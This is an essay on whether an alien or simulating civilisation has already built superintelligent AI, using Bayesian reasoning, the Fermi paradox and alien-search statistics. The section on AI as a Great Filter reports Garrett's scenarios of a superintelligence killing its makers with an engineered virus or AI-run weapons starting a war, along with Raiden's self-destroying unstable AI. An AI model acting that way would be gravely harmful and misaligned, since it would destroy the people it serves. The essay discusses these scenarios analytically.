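# Testing the claim that another civilisation has already built superintelligent AI

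## The claim, its versions and what counts as a test

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing about superintelligence concerns machines that people may build on Earth. A smaller body of work, scattered across philosophy, astronomy and internet forums, concerns machines that another civilisation may already have built. That civilisation could be alien, or it could be running our whole universe as a simulation on its own hardware.

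Versions of this claim vary widely in strength. *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, a forum essay meant to persuade a future AI to behave well, has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is only that the chance of some benevolent superintelligence already ruling the universe is greater than zero, which is true of almost any idea free of contradiction. The strong form puts the chance above one half. The philosopher Bostrom (2024) makes a comparably strong claim in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, that there is probably a "cosmic host", his name for whatever entity or entities have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. His candidates include superintelligences, galactic civilisations, simulators and gods. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio make only a conditional claim in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. If we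 ever detect an alien intelligence, they expect it to be electronic, because life around an older star could have had a head start of a billion years or more. Another forum post, *Does the universe contain a friendly artificial superintelligence?*, concludes that none exists anywhere, on the grounds that if one did we would all be omnipotent by now.

### Where it would be and what it would want

What could count for or against the claim depends first on where the machine is supposed to be. Bostrom treats a simulation, an immensely large or infinite universe, and a multiverse as separate routes to his host. About the part of the universe we can observe he is much less confident: it may contain other civilisations, but he thinks that "very far from certain" and arguably not even likely. So there are three versions of the claim to keep apart:

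- In the observable version, the superintelligence is somewhere from which its light, signals or probes have had time to reach us.
- In the remote version, it lies beyond our cosmic horizon or in another universe, and nothing passes between it and us.
- In the simulator version, it sits outside a simulation that contains us. Bostrom's simulation argument is the usual ground for taking this seriously. Influence here could run one way, from the simulator to us.

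A superintelligence is friendly if its goals include the welfare of other thinking beings, and unfriendly if they do not. Unfriendly ones range from a machine that has a use for the matter we are made of to one that has no interest in us and needs nothing we have. The table puts this last kind in its own column, "indifferent", and lists what one might look for from Earth in each case.

| Version | Friendly | Unfriendly | Indifferent |
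|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Help, contact or protection | Our planet or Sun put to other uses | Distant engineering works, or quiet |
| Remote | No trace | No trace | No trace |
| Simulator | Benevolent interventions | Harmful interventions, or an abrupt end | Natural laws that never bend |

The middle row follows from physics. Every other entry needs an auxiliary assumption, an added premise about the system's goals or abilities without which the claim predicts nothing. The argument in the forum post about omnipotence depends on several. Its author assumed that a friendly system would grant any request for omnipotence, that the newly omnipotent would leave their solar system and pass on the gift, and that they would have reached us by now. One commenter replied that a friendly AI would know better than to hand out omnipotence. Others pointed to the speed of light, and the author accepted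 that objection. He had planned to answer that a superintelligence could get around the limit with wormholes, but then remembered that a wormhole could not lead to a time before it was built.

### What has had time to reach us

We see a star 1,000 light-years away as it was 1,000 years ago. This delay hardly matters inside the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years across, because it could hide only a civilisation that began building on a large scale very recently. It matters much more for other galaxies. Suppose the light now reaching us from a galaxy left five billion years ago, and a superintelligence began work there four billion years ago. The superintelligence could have rebuilt the entire galaxy by now, but our telescopes would still show the galaxy as it was before the work began.

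Cosmologists distinguish two limits on how far we can see. The particle horizon is the distance to the most remote object whose light could have reached us since the universe began. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts it at about 46 billion light-years, far more than the universe's age would suggest, because space expanded while the light was travelling. We cannot see quite that far because the early universe was opaque. *The expanding universe* (2017) gives the cosmic background radiation, released when the universe turned transparent, as the present boundary of what we can observe.

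The event horizon separates events whose light will eventually reach us from events whose light never will. *Evolution of the Cosmological Horizons in a Concordance Universe* (2013) explains that the particle horizon depends only on the past, while the event horizon also depends on the future. In the model that Davis plots, the galaxies crossing our event horizon now are at a redshift of about 1.8, which means the light we see from them left when the universe was a little over a third of its present size. We can still see more distant galaxies as they were long ago, but if someone in one of them switches on a superintelligence today, light from that event will never reach us.

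### The Fermi paradox

The remote version therefore easily explains why we see nothing. The observable version faces the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many chances for other civilisations to arise and the lack of any sign of them. The name comes from a lunch at Los Alamos where the physicist Enrico Fermi suddenly asked his colleagues where everybody was. Eric Jones wrote to the three surviving guests in 1984, and the letters appear with his account in *Where Is Everybody?*. Herbert York recalled that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of Earth-like planets, life and technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. York remembered less clearly what followed, which was that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last. The lunch's date, 1950, comes from a *New Yorker* cartoon that another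 guest, Emil Konopinski, remembered discussing on the way there.

The astronomer Michael Hart made the argument that now carries Fermi's name, though Fermi published nothing on it. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, starts from what he calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He supposes that ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that colonies send out ships of their own. Without pauses between trips, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted about as long as a voyage, the crossing would take roughly twice that. So any species that set out more than about two million years ago has had time to get here. The Galaxy is some ten billion years old, or 5,000 periods of two million years, and Hart thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first two spacefaring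 species arose within the same period. He concludes that we are probably the first.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made the argument about machines instead of colonists. He argued that a self-replicating probe of roughly human-level intelligence could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years with the rockets of his day. This version of the argument bears most directly on superintelligence, because a system that could design such probes might well have built them.

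Whether it would have is disputed. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters published in Physics Today in 1982, the radio astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler had treated something possible as inevitable. Drake reckoned that one probe fast enough to give results within about a century would need about 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States then produced in a hundred years. He doubted that anyone would pay for slower probes that might achieve something only after 100,000 years. That doubt applies less to a machine that expects to last a billion years than to taxpayers who would die long before any results. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, adds that Hart's conclusion needs several unproven premises at once: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonisation fills the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the colonised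 worlds, and that colonies last for millions of years.

Hart objected that explanations based on alien preferences must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. If each civilisation independently has a 90 per cent chance of never spreading, the probability that none spreads is 35 per cent for ten civilisations and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. But the civilisations may not be independent. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might converge on shared values, and if they do, a hundred civilisations could be closer to one independent case than to a hundred.

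### Weighing an observation

*There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) argues that there is no paradox because the inference "we have not observed them, so they cannot exist" is logically invalid. That is correct, but we still need probabilities to work out whether seeing nothing should lower our confidence that other civilisations exist, and by how much.

The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before one takes an observation into account, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Divide the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under a rival and the result is the Bayes factor. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, connects them:

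posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

or, with a vertical bar for "given",

P(claim | observation) / P(rival | observation) = (P(claim) / P(rival)) × (P(observation | claim) / P(observation | rival))

The claim here is that somebody in our Galaxy built a superintelligence more than two million years ago, and the rival hypothesis is that nobody did. The observation is that no alien machines are openly at work in the Solar System. For illustration, this example starts from even odds and assumes that such a system would have an 80 per cent chance of having arrived here openly by now. The likelihood of the observation is then 0.2 under the claim and 1 under the rival, so the Bayes factor is 0.2. The odds of the claim fall from 1:1 to 1:5, and its probability falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. A reader who sides with Drake might put the chance of open arrival at 10 per cent, which would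 make the likelihood under the claim 0.9 and the claim's probability about 47 per cent. For the remote version of the claim, the likelihood is 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds.

Almost the whole disagreement between Hart and his critics comes down to that one likelihood, and nobody has measured it.

Meeting omnipotent beings could be strong evidence for a superintelligence even if not meeting them is only very weak evidence against one. In the omnipotence post, the author reasoned that if meeting them would be strong evidence for a superintelligence, their absence must be strong evidence against it. A commenter answered that for a meeting to be strong evidence, it need only be much more probable with a superintelligence than without. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of meeting them is 1 in 100 if the superintelligence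 exists and 1 in 100,000 if it does not. Meeting them would multiply the odds that it exists by 1,000. Not meeting them would multiply the odds by 0.99, which takes even odds to 49.7 per cent.

### What counts as a test

An observation tests the claim if somebody could obtain it and its probability differs between the claim and a rival. Tests vary in strength, and one with a Bayes factor of 0.99 is very weak because the observation is almost equally probable under both.

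Some claims are untestable in principle because the necessary observation is physically impossible. The remote version is one of these so far as it concerns events beyond the event horizon, but this conclusion depends on which physics is right. According to *The expanding universe*, a universe that contained only matter would have no event horizon, and an observer who waited long enough could see objects at any distance. Astronomers discovered only in the late 1990s that the expansion of our own universe is accelerating. A physical theory that implies other universes may still pass or fail tests in ours, but a success would not, without further argument, support the existence of a superintelligence in one of those universes, only the existence of the universes themselves.

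Other claims can't be tested with present instruments but could be with better ones. Radio signals are the standard example. The window usable from the ground runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz. Gray reports that surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz, about 3 per cent of that window, and that a targeted search of 800 stars had covered 2 gigahertz, about 22 per cent. Finding no signal in such limited searches is only weak evidence against the claim. Those searches date from 2004 or earlier, and reviews published in 2026 bring together newer work on technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as signals, waste heat or probes.

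Other claims are too vague for any instrument to test, because nobody has worked out what they make likely. Rees and Livio write in Scientific American that we will not be able to fathom the motives of the intelligences they describe. If so, we cannot use those motives to predict whether such intelligences would build giant structures in space or spend a billion years in quiet contemplation, and Rees and Livio allow for both. But they also predict that the first aliens we detect will not be organic and will not live on their ancestors' planet, and both predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it can be refuted in this way.

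Hart treated some of these cases as the same. He complained that no one had ever suggested a scientific way to test either the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilisations know of us and deliberately stay hidden, or the idea that civilisations destroy themselves. But a civilisation that destroyed itself might leave ruins that better telescopes or probes could find, while one that hides well enough leaves nothing to find. If an idea can't be tested, observation can't change the probability we first gave it, but that doesn't make the idea false.

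Explaining an observation already made is also different from predicting one. On the walk to that lunch in 1950, the group talked about flying saucers. The cartoon showed little green men carrying New York's public bins into a saucer, at a time when the city's newspapers were making a fuss about missing bins. Konopinski told Jones that Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it accounted for two separate phenomena. It did account for both, but the cartoonist had devised it to do so. To turn it into a prediction, someone would have to commit to something not yet known, such as that bins vanish only on nights when people report saucers, and then check.

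Evidence that is already known can still test a hypothesis, as long as its likelihood was fixed before anyone adjusted the hypothesis to fit it. Hart's Fact A was already well known in 1975, and it still counts against any hypothesis that made alien settlers probable. In the example above, a defender of the claim could say that the superintelligence is here and hides, or never came, and so raise the likelihood of an apparently empty Solar System from 0.2 to 1. But by the defender's own earlier figures, only a fifth of the claim's 50 per cent prior belonged to systems that would stay out of sight, so the adjusted claim starts at 10 per cent, against 50 for the rival. The posterior is still 17 per cent.

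## What friendly and unfriendly superintelligences are expected to do

An apparently empty Solar System is evidence against a superintelligence only to the extent that we would expect to detect one. The figures of 80 and 10 per cent in the earlier example were illustrations. Defensible estimates require assumptions about the system's goals and abilities, which the bare claim that another civilisation has built a superintelligence doesn't supply. We would expect to see signs of a system that aimed to turn every star into a power station, but perhaps not of one that only aimed to prove theorems.

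### Where assumptions about goals come from

The same problem came up in the dispute over intelligent design, the view that an intelligent designer made the complex parts of living things. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a truly intelligent designer would never have given the panda its "thumb", a crude spur of bone for stripping bamboo. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, thinks creationists have a good reply, which is to ask how Gould knows what the designer wanted. But this reply also badly weakens their own case, because if nobody knows what the designer wanted, the statement that a designer made the vertebrate eye implies little more than that vertebrates have eyes, which every rival theory also implies.

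We can test the claim that a superintelligence exists once someone specifies its goal. For example, Sober imagines an omnipotent being whose top priority was for everything to be purple. The existence of things that aren't purple refutes that hypothesis.

Ordinary science also needs added premises, as the philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out. To predict when an eclipse will happen, astronomers need the positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun as well as the laws of optics. Sober considers this acceptable because they have evidence for those positions that doesn't depend on the eclipse or on assuming that the optical theory is true.

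Sober shows what happens if we drop the ban on using the observation itself. For any theory N and any observation O that has already been made, the statement "either N is false or O is true" must be true, because O is true. If we add that statement to N, N now implies O. If N is "a superintelligence exists" and O is "the sky looks empty", the added statement becomes "if a superintelligence exists, the sky looks empty". Someone who believes this only because the sky looks empty has not tested anything. Neither has someone who merely assumes that a superintelligence would be conspicuous and then concludes that there isn't one.

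Sober's restriction is disputed. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence, not because it is untestable, and that the restriction would also forbid some clearly valid everyday reasoning. An archaeologist, for example, can recognise a tool before working out what anyone did with it. But archaeologists already know a great deal about people, and nobody has comparable knowledge of alien superintelligences.

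A better understanding of what superintelligences tend to want could make the claim testable, even without new telescopes. On Sober's definition, a proposition can become testable when we gain good reason to believe an auxiliary assumption. In *Intelligent Design Theory and the Supernatural* (2007), he prefers to ask whether a proposition is testable now, because we would have to know everything about the future of inquiry to call it untestable in principle.

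### No omnipotent beings, so no friendly superintelligence?

The forum post *Does the universe contain a friendly artificial superintelligence?* builds its assumptions into a definition. A friendly superintelligence, in the post's sense, is a computer system that meets three conditions:

- It can reason and solve problems.
- It helps human progress, cannot harm anybody and does not allow anybody to come to harm.
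- It far surpasses human intelligence and has invented molecular nanotechnology without anyone's help, which the author takes to make it omnipotent in practice.

The author assumed that such a system would make anyone omnipotent on request, and concluded that no such system exists because nobody has passed omnipotence on to us.

The author hardly needed to assume omnipotence, because the definition is so demanding. If a system that allows no harm to anybody had reached Earth with those powers, nobody here would ever break a leg. A single broken leg would therefore show that no such system has arrived. But this conclusion would cover only systems that fit the definition and have had time to reach us. One commenter noted that a civilisation might build a machine friendly only to its own goals, which might do nothing for us.

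One commenter objected that a friendly superintelligence would refuse to hand out omnipotence, but still thought its effects would definitely be noticeable. It might cure diseases or stop wars while keeping omnipotence to itself. On that view, the author looked for the wrong effect, but the lack of any noticeable effects is still strong evidence against a friendly superintelligence.

In a footnote, the author tried to rule out the possibility of refusal, arguing that if we allow for it, we implicitly treat the absence of omnipotent beings as evidence that the system exists. We would then have to treat their presence as evidence that the system doesn't exist, which makes no sense.

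### Conservation of expected evidence

One step in the footnote is correct. If the absence of something is evidence for a hypothesis, its presence must be evidence against it. To see why, let H be the hypothesis that a friendly superintelligence exists within reach of us, and E the observation of omnipotent beings. If H is true, it is true either along with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

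Because the weights P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, the prior probability of H is a weighted average of the two possible posterior probabilities and must lie between them. If one result would raise the probability of H, the other must lower it, and the less likely result must move it further. This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence. It means that nobody can plan an observation that will support their view whatever the result.

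The mistake comes earlier in the footnote, in counting the absence of omnipotent beings as evidence for a system that refuses all requests. Their absence is about as probable with such a system as without it, so it is almost no evidence either way.

Some numbers show the difference. Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.10, and suppose nothing except a friendly superintelligence could produce the signs we are looking for. If such a system would show itself 90 per cent of the time, then

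P(H | silence) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 0.011

If it would show itself only 1 per cent of the time, then

P(H | silence) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.099 / 0.999 ≈ 0.099

In both cases, the possible updated probabilities, weighted by their chances, average to the 0.10 we started with. With the conspicuous system, there was a 9 per cent chance of seeing it, which would have made us certain, and a 91 per cent chance of silence, which lowers the probability to 0.011. The table adds some values in between and a column for someone who starts from even odds.

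| Chance that the system would show itself | Probability after silence, starting from 0.10 | Probability after silence, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.091 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.497 |

Silence never raises the probability in this table. It could do so only if a friendly system made omnipotent beings rarer, perhaps by stopping anyone else from becoming omnipotent. Meeting an omnipotent being would then be evidence against the system's existence.

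Silence can also change which kind of friendly system is more probable. If the prior of 0.10 is split evenly between a conspicuous type that shows itself 90 per cent of the time and a discreet type that shows itself 1 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability of the conspicuous type from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent and raises that of the discreet type from 5 to 5.2 per cent. The probability that either exists drops from 10 to 5.7 per cent. So silence can favour a discreet superintelligence over a conspicuous one without making it more probable that a friendly superintelligence of some kind exists.

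### What we should expect to notice

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a similar inference. William Rowe described a fawn that is horribly burned in a distant forest fire and suffers for days before it dies. We can see no good that would justify God in allowing this, and Rowe concluded that there probably is none. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 with a condition he called CORNEA, short for "Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access". Under this condition, we can treat not seeing something as a sign that it isn't there only if it is reasonable to believe that we would probably have noticed a difference if it were.

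Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, illustrate this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to use it. The inspection is worthless because any viruses would be invisible. In their probabilistic version, an observation can be strong evidence for a hypothesis only if its probability is below 0.5 when the hypothesis is false.

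Here the hypothesis is that no friendly superintelligence is within reach of us, and E is silence. If a friendly system would show itself 1 per cent of the time, silence has a probability of 0.99 even when the hypothesis is false, and the argument fails the test just as the doctor's does. If the system would show itself 90 per cent of the time, silence has a probability of 0.10 when the hypothesis is false, and the argument passes. However, Wykstra and Perrine call evidence strong only if it could raise a neutral person's confidence in a hypothesis from about 50 per cent to about 99 per cent. Silence from a system that would show itself 90 per cent of the time is weaker than this, because it leaves a 9 per cent chance that the system exists, as the last column of the table shows. To meet their standard, the system would have to show itself about 99 per cent of the time.

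Weak evidence may still support an argument that fails the test. Wykstra and Perrine adapt an example from Sober in which a careless dealer lets a player see that the next card is red. This information doubles the chance that the card is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but it is still probably a different card.

In *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009), Justin McBrayer objects that CORNEA would rule out much of our ordinary evidence. A man who holds a lottery ticket and learns that there are a million tickets has excellent evidence that he will lose. Yet he would have learned the same thing if he were about to win, so his evidence seems to fail the test. Wykstra and Perrine answer that McBrayer has misread the condition, which concerns conditional probabilities and not what would happen in the most similar possible world. Suppose the man began by thinking it equally likely that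 his was the only ticket and that there were a million. Given only that he wins, the probability that there were a million tickets is about one in a million, so his evidence passes easily.

The forum post's argument differs from Rowe's because it concerns acts rather than reasons. Rowe argued from our failure to see God's reasons, and the gap between God's knowledge and ours gives some ground for expecting to miss them. A superintelligence might also have reasons we couldn't follow, but we can often see what somebody has done without understanding why. A dog can see the garage its owner has built without knowing what it is for. To expect to miss a superintelligence's acts as well, we need a further assumption, for instance that it hides (as in the zoo hypothesis) or has no reason to act here. By Sober's standard, that assumption needs support from something other than our having seen nothing.

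Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, says that sciences that study the distant past normally have to argue from absence, even where researchers had no great expectation of finding anything. Brewer proposes that such arguments are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses involved. For a superintelligence, those would include the hypotheses that it could cross interstellar distances and that it would choose to.

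### Whether silence counts more against unfriendly systems

An unfriendly superintelligence seems easier to rule out. Whatever it wants, it could use matter and energy to get more of it, and both are lying around everywhere. It also has fewer rules to follow than a friendly one, which has to leave inhabited planets alone. Some people have concluded that silence is much stronger evidence against unfriendly superintelligence than against friendly superintelligence. A friendly system might have noticed us and left us in peace, they say, but an unfriendly one would have taken the Earth apart. (If it had, of course, nobody would be here to discuss the matter.)

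The usual reply is that any expanding system would be visible whatever its values. Most planets are probably lifeless, so a rule against disturbing inhabited ones would hardly slow a friendly system. If the rule reduced its speed from 99.9999 to 99.999 per cent of the speed of light, crossing the Milky Way would take less than a year longer. Even at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the crossing would take about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. A friendly system would also have reasons to expand. More resources would let it support more happy lives, and it might want to reach other stars before an unfriendly rival did.

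This reply is convincing about speed, but it assumes a wish to expand, which could depend on values. Beings that evolved alongside others may have learned some restraint and some respect for their neighbours' territory. A machine built to share their values might inherit both, but one with goals picked more or less at random probably wouldn't.

Suppose that an unfriendly system would show itself 99 per cent of the time and a friendly one 95 per cent of the time, and that each has a prior probability of 5 per cent. Silence is five times as probable under the friendly hypothesis, so it favours friendly over unfriendly. But it also makes both very unlikely, leaving the friendly system with a probability of about 0.3 per cent and the unfriendly one with about 0.06 per cent. Using silence as a sign of friendliness therefore requires assuming that friendly systems are quiet much of the time, not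 just slightly more often than unfriendly ones.

The main argument that nearly every superintelligence would expand is that gaining resources and removing threats help with almost any goal. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet might try to control the surrounding stars, because it wanted more computing power or wasn't sure it had understood its own goals correctly. This argument satisfies Sober's rule because it doesn't rely on what the sky looks like.

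There are also reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would expand. Natural selection shaped us to reproduce, yet we invented contraception. A predator with enough territory doesn't seek more, because patrolling the extra land would waste effort. A machine might also reason that a colony many light-years away would be hard to supervise and could become a rival. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts the point, from a 2026 article by Popov, that prestige may not motivate machines as it does people, but rejects the idea that no AI would expand. Whether expansion is rational depends on the goal, and a machine that wanted to preserve life or knowledge could have good reason to spread quietly. Such a machine would be hard to see even as it expanded, which weakens the link between wanting to expand and being visible.

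### AI as the Great Filter

The machines may never start expanding. Robin Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever barrier stops nearly all matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. It could come early, if life rarely starts, or late, if civilisations rarely last. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is a late filter.

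Garrett argues that AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computation and data, while settling other planets is slow because energy and materials limit it. A civilisation is therefore likely to develop dangerous AI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy it. He describes two such disasters. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and unintentionally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

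He estimates that a civilisation able to communicate by radio lasts 100 to 200 years, and puts this into the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of factors to estimate how many such civilisations exist in the Galaxy at one time:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R* is the rate at which stars form, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the average number of planets per system that are suitable for life. Garrett takes the product of these three to be about 0.1. The next three factors are the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of those that develop advanced technology. He sets their product at 0.1, which he calls optimistic. L is the lifetime in years, so N is about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilisations at any time. With so few, it would be unsurprising that radio searches have found nothing.

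In a popular article, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024), Garrett gives a lifetime of less than 100 years. He counts from 1960, when people could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his date for superintelligence. By the same formula, 80 years would give 0.8 civilisations. He bases these lifetimes on our own history rather than on the silence, which counts in his favour by Sober's standard, but they come from one planet whose civilisation hasn't ended. The 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology is close to a guess, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If they are right, the Galaxy would be silent even if civilisations lasted for many thousands of years, and AI wouldn't be needed to explain the silence.

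A more direct objection is that the AI itself should survive and be visible. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) accepts that the window of 100 to 200 years might apply to biological civilisations, but argues that searches ought to pick up the activities of the machines that replace them. Garrett writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. He takes the lack of any sign of such civilisations as further support for a filter, but it supports his filter only if that filter stops the machines as well.

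He answers, most explicitly in the popular article, that competing military systems could destroy everything, "including the AI systems themselves". This answer works for the war but not for the virus, which would leave a superintelligence in sole possession of a planet and all its resources.

In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, the forum writer Raiden (2016) tries to fill this gap by suggesting that a superintelligent machine might go mad. A machine that rewrites itself might have goals that contradict each other, or that change whenever it examines them. It could become powerful enough to kill its makers and still be unstable enough to destroy itself. A commenter replied that the machine might first release simple self-replicating probes, which would carry on without it, and that some of its makers might survive and travel to other stars. Raiden answered that an unstable machine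 would acquire destructive technologies long before it could build such probes, and that any probe clever enough to colonise a galaxy might go mad in the same way.

That might be true of most such machines, but it has to be true of practically all of them. Garrett's optimistic figures imply that a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy about once a century. At that rate, ten million would have appeared over the past billion years. If their fates were independent, and each had even a 1 in 14 million chance of sending out something lasting and visible, there would be about an even chance that at least one had done so. A shared cause could have destroyed them all, but AI is an odd candidate. Another commenter on Raiden's post observed that people already fear AI, so other species might fear it too and decide not to build it. A better filter would be something that nobody suspects, such as a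 quirk of physics that makes a harmless-looking invention destroy the planet. Raiden suggested that civilisations might believe a persuasive proof that their AI was safe because its flaw was too well hidden to spot.

The claim that somebody has already built a superintelligence is false if automated weapons wipe out each civilisation first, but true if a superintelligence has killed its makers. In the second case, we still need to explain why we can't see the superintelligence.

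## Why a claim can explain every observation and predict none

We can easily think of reasons why we can't see a superintelligence. It might be hiding or dormant, or have lost interest in planets. In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), the astronomers Kipping and Wright work out how evidence bears on a hypothesis that allows for reasons like these. They write about alien life in general, from microbes on Mars to radio signals, but they define "aliens" to include anything derived from alien life, which covers machines.

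### A search as a yes-or-no experiment

Suppose an astronomer examines a number of targets, such as stars, and records each one as a detection or a null, meaning that nothing turned up. A fraction f of the targets really do have what the astronomer is looking for. Two other numbers describe how good the search is:

- The true positive probability (TPP) is the chance that the search detects aliens at a target that has them.
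- The confounding positive probability (CPP) is the chance that the search records a detection for some unrelated reason, such as interference from a satellite.

A confounding positive can occur even at a star that has aliens, if the satellite happens to pass while the aliens are silent. The probability of recording a detection at one target is therefore

P(detection | f) = CPP + (1 − CPP) × f × TPP

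One hypothesis is that none of the targets has aliens, so f = 0. The other is that some do, but it doesn't say how many. To calculate a likelihood for it, Kipping and Wright assume a uniform prior, which makes every value of f between 0 and 1 equally probable. The average value of f is then one half, and the probability of a detection at a single target is CPP + (1 − CPP) × TPP/2 if aliens exist in the sample. If they don't, it is just CPP. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor for aliens after a detection, and the same steps give the factor after a null:

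Bayes factor after a detection = 1 + (TPP/2) × (1/CPP − 1)

Bayes factor after a null = 1 − TPP/2

For example, if a search has a TPP of 0.8 and a CPP of 0.01, one detection would multiply the odds of aliens by about 41, and one null result would multiply them by 0.6. In a perfect search, with a TPP of 1 and a CPP of 0, one detection would settle the question because only aliens could cause it. One null result would only halve the odds, since the astronomer might have picked a star without aliens.

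### How many nulls it takes

After N nulls from a perfect search, the Bayes factor is 1/(N + 1). Somebody who starts from even odds therefore needs nine nulls to reach odds of 10 to 1 against aliens, a common threshold for "strong evidence". Somebody who starts at 10 to 1 in favour needs 99. No number of nulls will change the mind of somebody who starts out certain, and Kipping and Wright advise such people not to waste their time on experiments.

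A search that misses some aliens needs more nulls. The table applies the same method to less sensitive searches, again starting from even odds.

| TPP | Bayes factor after one null | Nulls needed for 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 999 |
| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

Nine is surprisingly few, and the number depends heavily on the uniform prior, which implies that half of all targets have aliens on average. Kipping and Wright chose that prior because it keeps the equations simple. They also mention the Jeffreys prior, which has a more rigorous justification and puts more weight on values of f near 0 and 1. With that prior, a perfect search would need 32 nulls.

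If the claim is instead that at most one star in a million has a superintelligence, with every fraction up to that limit equally probable, nine nulls lower the odds by only about one part in 220,000. A search that never missed one would need about ten million nulls to bring the odds to 10 to 1 against. Nine nulls are therefore good evidence that superintelligences aren't common, but they barely lower the odds that rare ones exist.

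### Aliens that could do or hide anything

We don't know whether aliens exist, have no data about them, and can't predict what they would or could do. Kipping and Wright identify two problems that follow from this.

They call the first "unbounded explanatory capacity". Sufficiently advanced aliens could explain any observation, even a door that swings at night. Suppose an astronomer records a detection whenever aliens could explain the data. Every target then counts as a detection, whether or not aliens exist, so the CPP is 1. The term (1/CPP − 1) becomes zero, and the Bayes factor after a detection is 1. The formula for a null result never applies, because this astronomer will never record one.

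The second problem is "unbounded avoidance capacity", which means that sufficiently elusive aliens could explain any failure to find them. For example, a survey of the surface of Mars might find nothing because the life there is deep underground. If aliens could evade every possible search, the TPP would be 0 and both formulas would give 1, so the astronomer would learn nothing from any result.

In practice, we know only that aliens might be able to evade every search. Kipping and Wright consider this weaker assumption too, and object that nobody can justify a figure for the TPP, even one as low as 0.01, without assuming something about how evasive aliens are. This is a serious difficulty, but an unknown TPP may still be above zero. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in five chance that all aliens hide perfectly, and that otherwise a search always detects any that are present.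 Nine nulls then give a Bayes factor of 0.28. A million nulls bring it close to 0.2, the lowest it can go, because more nulls can't rule out perfect hiding. The table above is more optimistic because it treats missed detections as independent, which they wouldn't be if aliens shared a policy of hiding.

Kipping and Wright recommend searching for things that no known natural or human process could produce. Astronomers can estimate the TPP and CPP of such a search without guessing what aliens want. However, an undiscovered natural process might cause a detection, so astronomers would have to show that this is improbable before announcing aliens.

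### Compatible with everything

In describing unbounded explanatory capacity, Kipping and Wright write that the likelihood of any phenomenon under the alien hypothesis "is high and approaches unity". This can't be literally true, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1 under any hypothesis. For example, a door will either swing or stay still tonight. Aliens might want either, so both outcomes are compatible with the alien hypothesis, but they can't both have a probability close to 1.

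This objection doesn't affect the calculation with a CPP of 1, which concerns the label "aliens could explain this". We may learn a lot from an outcome itself, but we learn nothing from the label because every outcome receives it.

Suppose an observation has ten possible outcomes. A vague claim about a superintelligence gives us no reason to expect one of them more than another, so each has a probability of 0.1. Under a rival theory, one outcome has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine share the remaining 0.1. If we observe the outcome that the rival theory made likely, the Bayes factor is 9 to 1 in favour of the rival, even though the vague claim is also compatible with that outcome.

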